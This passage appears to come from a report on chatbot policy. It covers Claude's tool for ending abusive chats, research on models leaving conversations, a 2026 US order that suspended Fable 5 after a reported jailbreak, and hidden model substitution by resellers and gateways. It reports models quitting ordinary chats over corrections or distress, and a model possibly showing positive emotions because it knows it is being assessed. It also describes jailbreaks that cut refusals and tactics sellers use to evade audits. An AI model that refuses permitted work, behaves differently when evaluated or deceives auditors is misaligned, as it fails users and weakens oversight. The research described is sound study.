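Fable 5.1's account was probably correct. Models are often wrong about themselves, but Fable 5.1 was describing text in its own context, which is easier to get right than its name or version, and its account closely matches the rules that Ensign and colleagues recorded a year earlier. A model may therefore have the tool even if its published prompt never mentions it, so it is unclear whether several models have it, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Neither the April prompt for Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* nor the November prompt for Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) mentions the tool.

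Users who want to know what could get them cut off must therefore rely on a 2025 announcement or ask the chatbot. Anthropic could publish these rules without much risk. Knowing them might help users stay just below the threshold, but the warning already shows users where it is.

Operators can also build their own version. Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, gives the model a tool to block a user from all conversations for a period the model chooses. The block can be permanent, though Ensign and colleagues report that this tends to happen only after abuse or serious breaches of the app's terms. Unlike a Claude user whose chat has been ended, a blocked Auren user cannot open another one, so a mistaken block does much more harm.

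### Offering other models a way out

Ensign, Sleight and Fish ran the main study of when models leave conversations. Fish works for Anthropic and Ensign was in its fellowship programme, so the study is not independent of the company, but they published their code and data. They gave models three ways to leave.

| Method | How the model leaves | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a function | It may forget the option in a long chat |
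| String | It writes a set word, "SWITCHCONVERSATION" | The word can be hard to remove from what the user sees |
| Prompt | After a reply, an inserted message asks whether it wants to continue | It may misread the question or favour whichever option comes first |

In every version, the instructions also stated that the model's choice would not affect the current conversation. The experiment therefore measured requests to leave. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, sometimes responded as if its choice should have ended the conversation. In one case it called the tool 13 times, reported that every attempt had failed, and then wrote the story the user wanted.

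The researchers used two collections of real ChatGPT conversations. WildChat contains a million that users shared in return for free access, and ShareGPT contains 95,000 that users posted online. The researchers took a quarter of the English conversations from WildChat. Three openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B, each generated a new reply to every user message, using the earlier part of the original conversation as context. The researchers then counted the conversations in which a model generated at least one request to leave.

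The rates ran from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think these are too high for two reasons:

- **Borrowed replies.** The models were continuing conversations that ChatGPT had begun. In a separate test, models were up to four times as likely to leave after a reply by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as after one of their own. The researchers could not fully explain this.
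- **False exits.** Of 8,319 WildChat conversations that Qwen appeared to want to leave under the prompt method, 1,852, or 22%, were misunderstandings. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, Qwen might translate the question about leaving instead of answering it.

After both corrections, the estimate falls to between 0.06% and 7%. This assumes that every rate was inflated by the largest factor the researchers saw, so the true figures could be higher. Even 0.06% would be a lot of conversations for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But none of the three models was a Claude model. The experimental instructions also let a model leave for almost any reason, while Claude's allow it only as a last resort.

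The researchers also sorted Qwen's reasons for leaving, which included abuse and harmful requests, as expected, but also disgusting subjects, messages in capital letters and users who pretended to be the assistant. Sometimes Qwen left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, with the explanation that it could no longer be relied on to give accurate information. It also left some conversations about mental health, and even writer's block, because it had difficulty handling the emotion.

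### Leaving and refusing

A model that refuses a request remains available for the next one. Ensign and colleagues found that models sometimes left a conversation without having refused anything. This happened in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, which suggests that leaving is not just a stronger form of refusal.

BailBench is a set of 1,630 single messages, based on the situations that Qwen had left, for comparing more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available models. Models that refused more often did not clearly leave more often, although the statistical tests were inconclusive.

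The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, to make two Qwen models less likely to refuse. This raised the share of cases in which the models left the conversation without refusing from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Removing the internal pattern behind refusals from one of the models raised the figure from 3% to as much as 31%, but only with some exit methods. A model that can no longer refuse may therefore still leave if it has a way to. This is the study's most interesting result for model welfare, because it suggests that refusal training is not the only reason models leave.

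The figures for leaving without refusing are partly estimates. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so nobody can see whether it would have refused. The researchers measured refusals separately and, for each message, multiplied the rate of leaving by the rate of not refusing. If a model leaves half the time, and those are exactly the times it would refuse, the true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but this method gives 25%.

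The exits are also doubtful evidence of stable preferences. The messages that led a model to leave varied considerably between the three methods. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of harmless conversations when the option to leave came first in the question, and 11% when it came second. When the researchers gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word, it used that tool to avoid awkward questions too. The researchers reply that people's preferences also change with the wording of a question. This is true, but the order of two options would rarely make a person leave most ordinary conversations.

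BailBench also doesn't cover the situation Claude's tool is meant for. Its messages have no conversation history, so none show a user becoming more abusive over time or repeating a request after several refusals.

### A cheap precaution for the model

The welfare argument is that if there is a small chance that a model can suffer, and letting it leave a few extreme conversations has almost no downside, the precaution is reasonable even for people who don't believe that Claude has feelings. Ensign and colleagues add that without an exit, a model has to keep answering a user who abuses it, even if it has written that it wants to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal team working on model welfare, and that its public position on possible consciousness distinguishes it from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

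Sceptics can answer that the evidence for the small chance comes largely from what models write about themselves, which depends on who is asking. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated more joy and less fear when the question came with an introduction from the company's welfare team. Mowshowitz, who takes model welfare seriously, suspects in *Fable and Mythos* that training taught the model to show positive emotions when it knows it is being assessed. The same model said in interviews that it wanted to be able to end abusive conversations, which it already could, but this is weak evidence of a real interest.

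Weak evidence is enough to justify letting Claude end conversations if doing so causes little harm, but the harm is hard to check. It falls mainly on people whom Claude cuts off by mistake, and Anthropic has not published how many there are. Based on the rules, the harm seems small, since Claude tries several times to redirect the user and gives a warning first, and the user can reopen the conversation by editing a message.

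The precaution may also do little for the model. Mowshowitz notes that people who care deeply about model welfare find Anthropic's efforts feeble, while those who don't care find them stupid or even dangerous. The first group has a point about this feature, because an abusive user can start again immediately and the last-resort rule keeps Claude in the conversation through most of the abuse. A temporary block like Auren's would protect the model better, but it would punish the user more for any mistake. Users can certainly suffer, and as long as it is so uncertain whether the model can, Anthropic seems right to favour the user.

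### People who might be better off if the chat stopped

A long conversation can itself harm someone, for instance when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusion. Ending the chat would interrupt this pattern. It would also remove the transcript the model had been building on, which was the purpose of Bing's turn limit. Ensign and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's persona can drift over a long conversation, so a fresh start may also improve the replies.

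But someone absorbed in a delusion can open a new chat and paste in the old one. They might also take a sudden ending as proof that they found something the company wants to hide. Anthropic does not use the tool for this purpose, and the rule against ending chats in a mental health crisis would often forbid it. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to stay in the conversation when a user shows signs of mania or psychosis, avoid reinforcing the false belief, share its concerns openly, and suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. If the user wants to leave, Claude should not try to keep them talking.

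Time limits seem better suited to this problem than letting the model end the chat. A limit like the two hours a day that Character.AI briefly set for minors is predictable, and users don't have to take it as a judgement on what they wrote. Bing's experience suggests that a very low limit will annoy the many users who are in no danger.

### People who need the chat to continue

Suppose a man who has been drinking since his wife left spends half an hour calling Claude useless and ignoring its attempts to change the subject. He has not mentioned harming himself. Under the rules, Claude could warn him and then close the chat, even though it may be the only thing he is talking to. De Freitas and colleagues found that people expected to grieve if an AI companion turned cold, and an angry, lonely person could feel similarly rejected when Claude ends the chat.

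Anthropic's reply is the exception for people at risk, which is a good rule if Claude recognises the risk. But anger can hide it, and Qwen left some users because they were distressed, which shows how badly an uncalibrated model might choose. Claude is far more capable and has much stricter instructions, so it should do better, but no public test shows how much better. Anthropic tests how its models respond to messages about suicide and self-harm, including ambiguous ones. It runs those tests without the system prompt, which describes the tool for ending chats, so they are unlikely to show whether Claude would use the tool wrongly.

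Leaving someone in danger is also a much worse mistake than staying with someone who is merely abusive. The person in danger may have nobody else to turn to, whereas staying with an abusive user leads only to some unpleasant text and whatever harm the model might suffer. Claude should therefore stay when in doubt. It could also include crisis line details in its warning, which would do no harm if the user turned out to be safe. OpenAI's router handles sensitive messages by switching models, which can be jarring but still gives the person a reply.

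Ensign and colleagues looked for messages that models would refuse without leaving the chat. Encouragingly, the most effective examples involved immediate danger to other people, such as a user asking for help covering up a bomb they had planted in a crowded building. The researchers' explanation is that a model that stays might still talk the user out of it.

### Whether the feature implies feelings

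Critics can also object that a chatbot that ends a chat looks hurt, so users may believe it has feelings that do not exist. Some will feel guilty towards the program or become more attached to it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge "potential harms in unintentionally overclaiming feelings". Describing the ending as the chatbot's decision can also draw attention away from the company, which wrote the rules and is responsible for their bad results.

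The objection applies more to how companies describe an ending than to the ending itself. Bing told users "I prefer not to continue", as if it had a preference, when the cause may have been a filter Microsoft set up to avoid bad publicity. "Claude has ended this chat" describes only what happened, since the model did call the tool. Fable 5's published prompt went further by referring to Claude "being mistreated", but users do not see that text unless they look for it.

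It would be better for Anthropic to keep the notice neutral, explain the uncertainty about Claude's welfare on a linked page, and state the specific reason the chat ended, such as repeated requests for illegal material. Presenting the feature as ordinary moderation would avoid any mention of feelings, but it would conceal why the company built it. The warning should already have told the user what the problem was, but a written reason would also give someone Claude cut off by mistake something to dispute when they press "Give feedback".

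## The government order that shut off Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, from all customers worldwide to comply with a US Commerce Department order. Unlike users whose chat Claude has ended, these customers could not open a new chat with the same model. Anthropic told users that evening that it disagreed with the order. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

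### One Friday in June

The times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and copies of service notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (both 2026).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed the model's safeguards |
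| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service, AWS, tells its customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
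| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic knew for much of Friday that officials wanted the model gone, and it could have told people that afternoon to save their work. But it was still trying to change the officials' minds, and a public warning might have alarmed customers about an order that might never come. Once the letter arrived, a grace period was hardly possible. The order took effect immediately, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Even someone watching the status page would have had little or no time to prepare, since the notice was headed "We've suspended access".

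### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it sent either model abroad or gave any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated outside the country. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

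Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most people abroad. It would not have identified a French tourist using Claude in a Chicago hotel, whose connection looks the same as an American guest's. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and Fortune (2026) also reported that the company could not effectively check. The API made the problem harder because an operator's software sends the request, and Anthropic may know nothing about the person using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign staff could also reach the model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents.

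Mythos 5, which had only a small group of approved users, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for four days some organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who had access, since it could approve a list of organisations but not the anonymous public who used Fable 5.

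Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Dean Ball, who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits days earlier, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship. Around 18 June there were reports that Fable 5 had returned, some of which mentioned nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) published one of these reports and later corrected it, because both models were still suspended on 22 June.

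### What people saw when the model stopped

Claude told users that Fable 5 was "currently unavailable", suggested Opus 4.8 or another model, and linked to Anthropic's statement. A reader of Willison's newsletter, simonw, pasted the message into the comments and added, "I was on a roll, this sucks."

Unlike after a classifier block, no other model took over automatically, so users had to choose a replacement themselves. The same was true in GitLab, a software development platform, where people who selected Fable 5 in the chat got an error until they picked another model, according to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026). GitLab then removed Fable 5 from the service. Because users of these products chose the replacement, they could not mistake an Opus answer for one from Fable. But it was three in the morning in London, and an agent working unattended would have stopped until its owner came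 back.

Some operators explained the shutdown to their customers better than others. GitHub (2026) updated the top of its Fable 5 launch announcement with an apology, a list of Claude models that still worked and a link to Anthropic's statement. Netlify, a web hosting company with its own AI gateway, posted a notice about failing requests more than six hours after users had lost access, according to Pingoru's *Claude Fable 5 unavailable* (2026). It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 did not return until July. Another gateway, LLM Gateway, replaced the failures with a clear error and stopped its router from choosing Fable 5, but it attributed the pause to "a usage-policy matter with the upstream provider" and did not mention the government on that page.

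Anthropic's statement contained no advice about unfinished work. Users could continue the same chat with the older Opus 4.8, though probably without Fable 5's private reasoning. A development project at the technology site ServeTheHome was "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at the task (*Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

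Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. In a court filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion wrote that it had "instantaneously" lost the tool at the centre of its development, and called the harm "existential". A company suing for an urgent remedy has reason to describe the harm strongly, and Legion had used Fable 5 for only three days. Its complaint about competition is still reasonable, because it could not recover the time it lost.

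### Refunds and missing days

Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. According to TechTimes, some customers received discount offers by email, others had to ask support for money back, and some were told they had cancelled too quickly to qualify. These reports are second-hand and do not include the number of people who got a refund.

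The general rules in Anthropic's help centre give customers in the European Economic Area and the UK a partial refund within 14 days of purchase. They exclude usage credits, which customers buy to pay for use beyond their plan (Anthropic). Someone who had bought credits for Fable 5 could spend them on another Claude model but could not get a refund under those rules.

The shutdown also interrupted an introductory offer for subscribers. In its launch post, Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, and to announce any changes in advance. Subscribers got the first four of those 14 days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for seven more days and let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out the shortfall, as the total was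 only 11 days. Hours before the offer was due to end on 7 July, Anthropic extended it to 12 July after a backlash, as Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reports. The extension brought the total to 16 days, two more than promised, though the launch post had not mentioned a usage cap.

Anthropic later made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive plans and gave some other subscribers one-time credits to ease the change. It did not present the credits as compensation for the shutdown.

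### What Anthropic told its users

In its statement, Anthropic named the two models it was disabling, told customers that all its others would keep working, and cited the government's order as the cause. It apologised and promised further details within 24 hours, but could not say when the models would return. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so it could offer only its "understanding" that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5.

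Two days earlier, Anthropic had apologised for hiding limits on AI development work. It had much less reason to be secretive about the shutdown. It could weaken some answers without users noticing, but it could not hide the loss of its best model, and the explanation put the responsibility on the government. Users who knew where the order came from could also direct their complaints to the government, as Legion did. The Reddit users Tom's Guide quotes were mostly angry with the government, but without an official reason for the order, some of them guessed that an OpenAI executive had called in a favour.

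The statement also presented Anthropic's side of a dispute. It described the order as a directive to suspend access, whereas Lutnick's letter required a licence and explained how to apply for one. This difference in wording had no practical effect on Friday night, because Anthropic had no licence, but the public could not check the wording until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Anthropic also wrote that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find too. On 30 June it disclosed that Fable 5 had, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The omission favoured Anthropic, although the later tests support the main point of its first account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security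 company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic's tests cover only the examples in that report and cannot rule out that a skilled attacker would have got more from the same weakness.

### The government's explanations

Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. Officials explained the decision mainly through anonymous briefings and posts on X, and their accounts differed.

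- An administration official told Axios that a company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).
- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes that post and reports a separate worry, that China might have gained access to Mythos.
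- Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" and alleged that nobody could reach Amodei, who was supposedly at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives had responded within 15 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The jailbreak is the best supported of these reasons, because both sides agree that officials raised it. But a customer deciding whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild a product on another model needed to know which problem the government wanted solved. Anthropic might fix a jailbreak in days, while strengthening the government's defences would take weeks, and a shutdown over suspected Chinese access might have no clear end. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source who thought the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels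 safe, secure and happy".

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department about the action in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The fullest public answer came in July, after Fable 5 had returned. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm Amazon's role and said no review by other departments had been necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

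Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the evaluation. According to Anthropic, researchers there agreed that both the original safeguards and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the government thought even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but Kessler did not say this in the testimony S&P Global reports.

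The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long advised companies that using software through the cloud is not an export, and that it had never before imposed such a control on access to an AI model. The bureau normally sends this kind of letter privately to a single company, so the procedure has no step for warning the company's customers.

### The safeguards after 1 July

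Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in a post on X, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Fable 5 became available again in all countries through Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on other companies' cloud services as soon as it could.

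Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When triggered, it switched users to Opus 4.8 and labelled the switch, as the other classifiers did. It also caused extra false alarms in coding, so the model that programmers got back was slightly more restricted than before.

The company also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If governments adopted such a scale, users might at least be able to tell which jailbreaks could lead a government to shut off a model they use.

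Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. These commitments could make another emergency order less likely, but none covers customers' notice, unfinished work or refunds if the government issues one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

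## Undisclosed model substitution by resellers, gateways and faulty routing

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, people who requested it found out that it was gone. But a different model can also answer under the requested model's name, and the customer sees a normal-looking answer. Providers sometimes do this deliberately for safety, as OpenAI did in Codex. Other common causes are a seller running a cheaper model to save money, a gateway trying a second model after the first returns an error, and a fault misrouting the request.

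Customers often can't tell whether a dishonest reseller, a gateway or a routing fault caused a substitution, because all three can look like an ordinary dip in the quality of a model's answers. The right response depends on the cause. A customer should leave a dishonest reseller, but may only need to change a setting on a gateway, and should report a routing fault as a bug.

### Sellers with a reason to cheat

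A seller can cut costs by replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family, or by quantising the model, which means storing its learned numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that a busy seller might also move requests from the model the customer paid for to a less crowded variant, without meaning to deceive anyone.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of what it calls shadow APIs, provides the best evidence that resellers substitute models. Shadow APIs sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. Their customers include people in places such as China and Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its API, and researchers who find the official prices too high. Gateways that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, don't count as shadow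 APIs.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the services in the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same addresses in other code, the researchers found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

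They then tested eight models through each of three popular shadow APIs, for 24 combinations. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the shadow APIs. The researchers also fingerprinted the models by sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

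A failed check does not prove fraud. An unstable service can also give worse answers, and a fingerprint that matches a cheaper model makes substitution likely but not certain. These tests also can't show what the seller knew, since the seller might have bought access from another reseller. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the sellers for an explanation, because a warning could have changed how they behaved during the audit. Still, a customer who needs medical answers has good reason to avoid a service that scores 37%, whatever the cause.

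Substitution can also harm people other than the customer. A safety researcher who tests "GPT-5" through a shadow API may publish results about a different model. In the audit, the shadow APIs' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so the published results could make the real model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Gateways that turn an error into an answer

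Customers often want a gateway to switch models during an outage. An online shop, for example, would usually rather have its help desk answer from a second-choice model than show an error. The switch becomes a problem when the gateway makes it look like an ordinary successful request.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, found that Bifrost, an open-source gateway, could by default send a failed request for an Anthropic model to another provider. This happened when Anthropic's service was overloaded or had reached a usage limit, and even when it had rejected the request as invalid. Bifrost then returned the other provider's answer in Anthropic's format with HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. The change of provider appeared only in the response headers, technical data that most apps don't show users.

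A developer who monitored only for errors would therefore see nothing wrong. Bifrost also forwarded the customer's authentication headers during a fallback, so login details meant for one company could reach another. Liu and colleagues ran the fallback tests against simulated providers on their own machines, so the results show what the software can do but not how often real customers are affected. The tests did not cover commercial gateways that run on the seller's servers.

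A gateway can also send a request to the right model but change what the model reads. Providers use different conversation formats, so the gateway has to translate between them. In one experiment, a translation lost the marker showing that a tool had failed. Two Gemini models followed the relevant instruction in all 30 trials with the marker and in none without it. A user would see the model suddenly ignore instructions and might well suspect a cheaper substitute.

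In a set of artificial requests, 127 of 685 translations silently changed information that the other format could have carried. The researchers chose those requests to cover unusual combinations of features, so the rate in normal use is probably lower. When they used valid requests recorded from real coding agents, 4 of 98 translations made such changes.

In October 2026, the researchers reported 26 issues to the projects concerned. By 15 October, after two weeks at most, maintainers had fixed seven, partly fixed one and closed one without a reply, while 17 remained open. Many of the reports concerned translation, and the totals do not show whether Bifrost changed its fallback.

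### An outage at GitHub Copilot

GitHub told users about its rerouting while it was happening. On 20 July 2026, its coding assistant, Copilot, began having trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from an outside provider. According to GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), the company first reported a problem at 16:03 UTC. At 16:39 it told users that the provider was returning errors, that GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic, and that they should choose another model for now. It declared the incident over at 18:37.

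GitHub did not say whether the traffic went to other servers running the same model or to a different model. Programmers could not tell from the notice which code to check again. They would also have had to visit the status page to learn about the rerouting, unless Copilot itself told them.

Pickaxe, a smaller company, has described its own hidden fallback more fully. A user, tramppapazian7123, asked in *Is this a bug ,why my model always be Grok?* why an AI tool they were building on Pickaxe's platform kept answering as Grok. Staff found that the preview let people select models their accounts could not use. The system then switched to Grok while the screen still showed the chosen model. Staff promised to label or block unavailable models.

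Pickaxe also shows a "Fallback" badge when a backup model answered, but only to the person who built the tool. Pickaxe's *See when a fallback model answered* explains that fallback had been hiding provider outages from both builders and their users.

### The wrong label at Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI search engine that lets paying subscribers choose among several companies' models. In November 2025, subscribers accused it of answering with Claude Haiku 4.5 when they had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs about three times as much. Some had noticed vaguer answers, and others had inspected the traffic between their browser and Perplexity. The browser script *Perplexity Model Watcher* (MaxScorpy, 2025) compared two hidden fields, one for the selected model and one for the displayed model, and glowed red when they differed.

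remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a post on a software company's blog, relays a reply from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. According to this second-hand account, Srinivas said that Perplexity sometimes used a fallback model when demand for the chosen model was high, when that model returned an error, or to prevent fraud after long, heavy use. The fault was in the icon under the answer, which gave the wrong model's name. Srinivas said the company had fixed the icon and would try out banners to make switches clearer.

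If this explanation is right, Perplexity switched models deliberately but, through a fault, failed to report the switch correctly. Some subscribers thought it suspicious that the bug saved the company money. That is weak evidence of intent, because a service short of capacity would naturally fall back on a smaller model. But according to remio's coverage, users reportedly found "Haiku" in the request their browser sent to Perplexity, before Sonnet could have failed, which does not fit an error-driven fallback very well. A rule about heavy use or another bug could explain it.

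Correcting the icon met only part of what subscribers asked for. They also wanted a clear warning before a switch and a setting to turn fallback off, even if that meant waiting or getting an error. In remio's account, Srinivas promised neither a right to refuse the switch nor an end to the fallbacks.

### Sonnet 4 on the wrong servers

Anthropic's best-documented routing fault did not involve another model at all. On 5 August 2025 it began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for a coming version of the service, which could take in a million tokens at once. The same model ran there under a different configuration and gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives unusually detailed figures:

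| Where people used Sonnet 4 | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's service, at first | About 0.8% of requests |
| Anthropic's service, worst hour on 31 August | 16% of requests |
| Claude Code, over the whole incident | About 30% of users, at least once |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% of requests |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% of requests |

The increase in late August followed a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers. The company developed a fix for the routing on 4 September. By 16 September it had finished installing the fix on its own services and Google's, but not yet on Amazon's.

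A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. As a result, the problem affected fewer people than it would have if the chances were independent, but those people got one poor answer after another.

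Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted the notice users saw about a week before the full account. It referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was fair for the month as a whole, but a Claude Code user who had struggled for days would not have guessed that almost a third of users had hit the same fault.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other interfered with how the model chose its next word. Anthropic admitted that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms were too mixed to suggest a single cause. The company insisted that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders could not check that claim, though the detail in the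 postmortem makes it more believable.

Similar complaints can arise without any routing fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to Claude Code caused a run of complaints in spring 2026, while the model and the API stayed the same. Users who notice a decline often suspect a swap. In the forum thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, staff at the code editor Cursor told one such user that Cursor never swaps a chosen model. This may be true, but the user had to take their word for it.

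### Why occasional substitution is hard to catch

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* set out to learn what a suspicious customer could establish from the outside. The customer sends prompts and sees only the replies, perhaps with a little technical data. They also have a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison. The seller knows that someone may be checking, and has several ways to avoid getting caught:

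- It can quantise the model, which changes the replies only slightly.
- It can answer some requests with the real model and others with the substitute, at random.
- It can recognise well-known test questions and give those to the real model.
- It can remove technical data from the replies, leaving the customer less to examine.

The paper evaluates several ways to detect these tactics. One is a classifier, a program trained to recognise which model wrote a text. In earlier research, classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 48% and 52%, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its quantised version. When asked directly, models correctly stated their own size or quantisation less than 5% of the time.

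A more sophisticated test compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the seller and one from the trusted copy. It scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token, then calculates how much more similar replies are within each set than between the sets. It repeats this calculation many times, randomly shuffling the replies between the sets each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the differences after shuffling, the two sets probably came from different models.

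A test's power is the share of dishonest sellers it detects. Against quantised versions of smaller models, this test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate at which it would flag honest sellers by chance. Its power was higher against larger models, unless the seller mixed in genuine replies.

The mathematics shows why mixing works so well. If p is the share of requests that the real model answers, the customer sees this mixture:

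mixture = p × real model + (1 − p) × substitute

If a seller substitutes another model on a fraction 1 − p of requests, its output distribution differs from the real model's by (1 − p) × (substitute − real model). With 10% substitution, the difference is a tenth of what it would be if the seller always substituted. The test uses the square of that difference, so the signal is only a hundredth as large. Such a seller is therefore far more than ten times harder to catch with this test than one who always substitutes.

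Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word and give an auditor much more to compare. But in March 2025 Anthropic's API did not provide them, and a seller that recognises an audit can run the real model to produce the right numbers.

### How API-TAIL finds replies that don't belong

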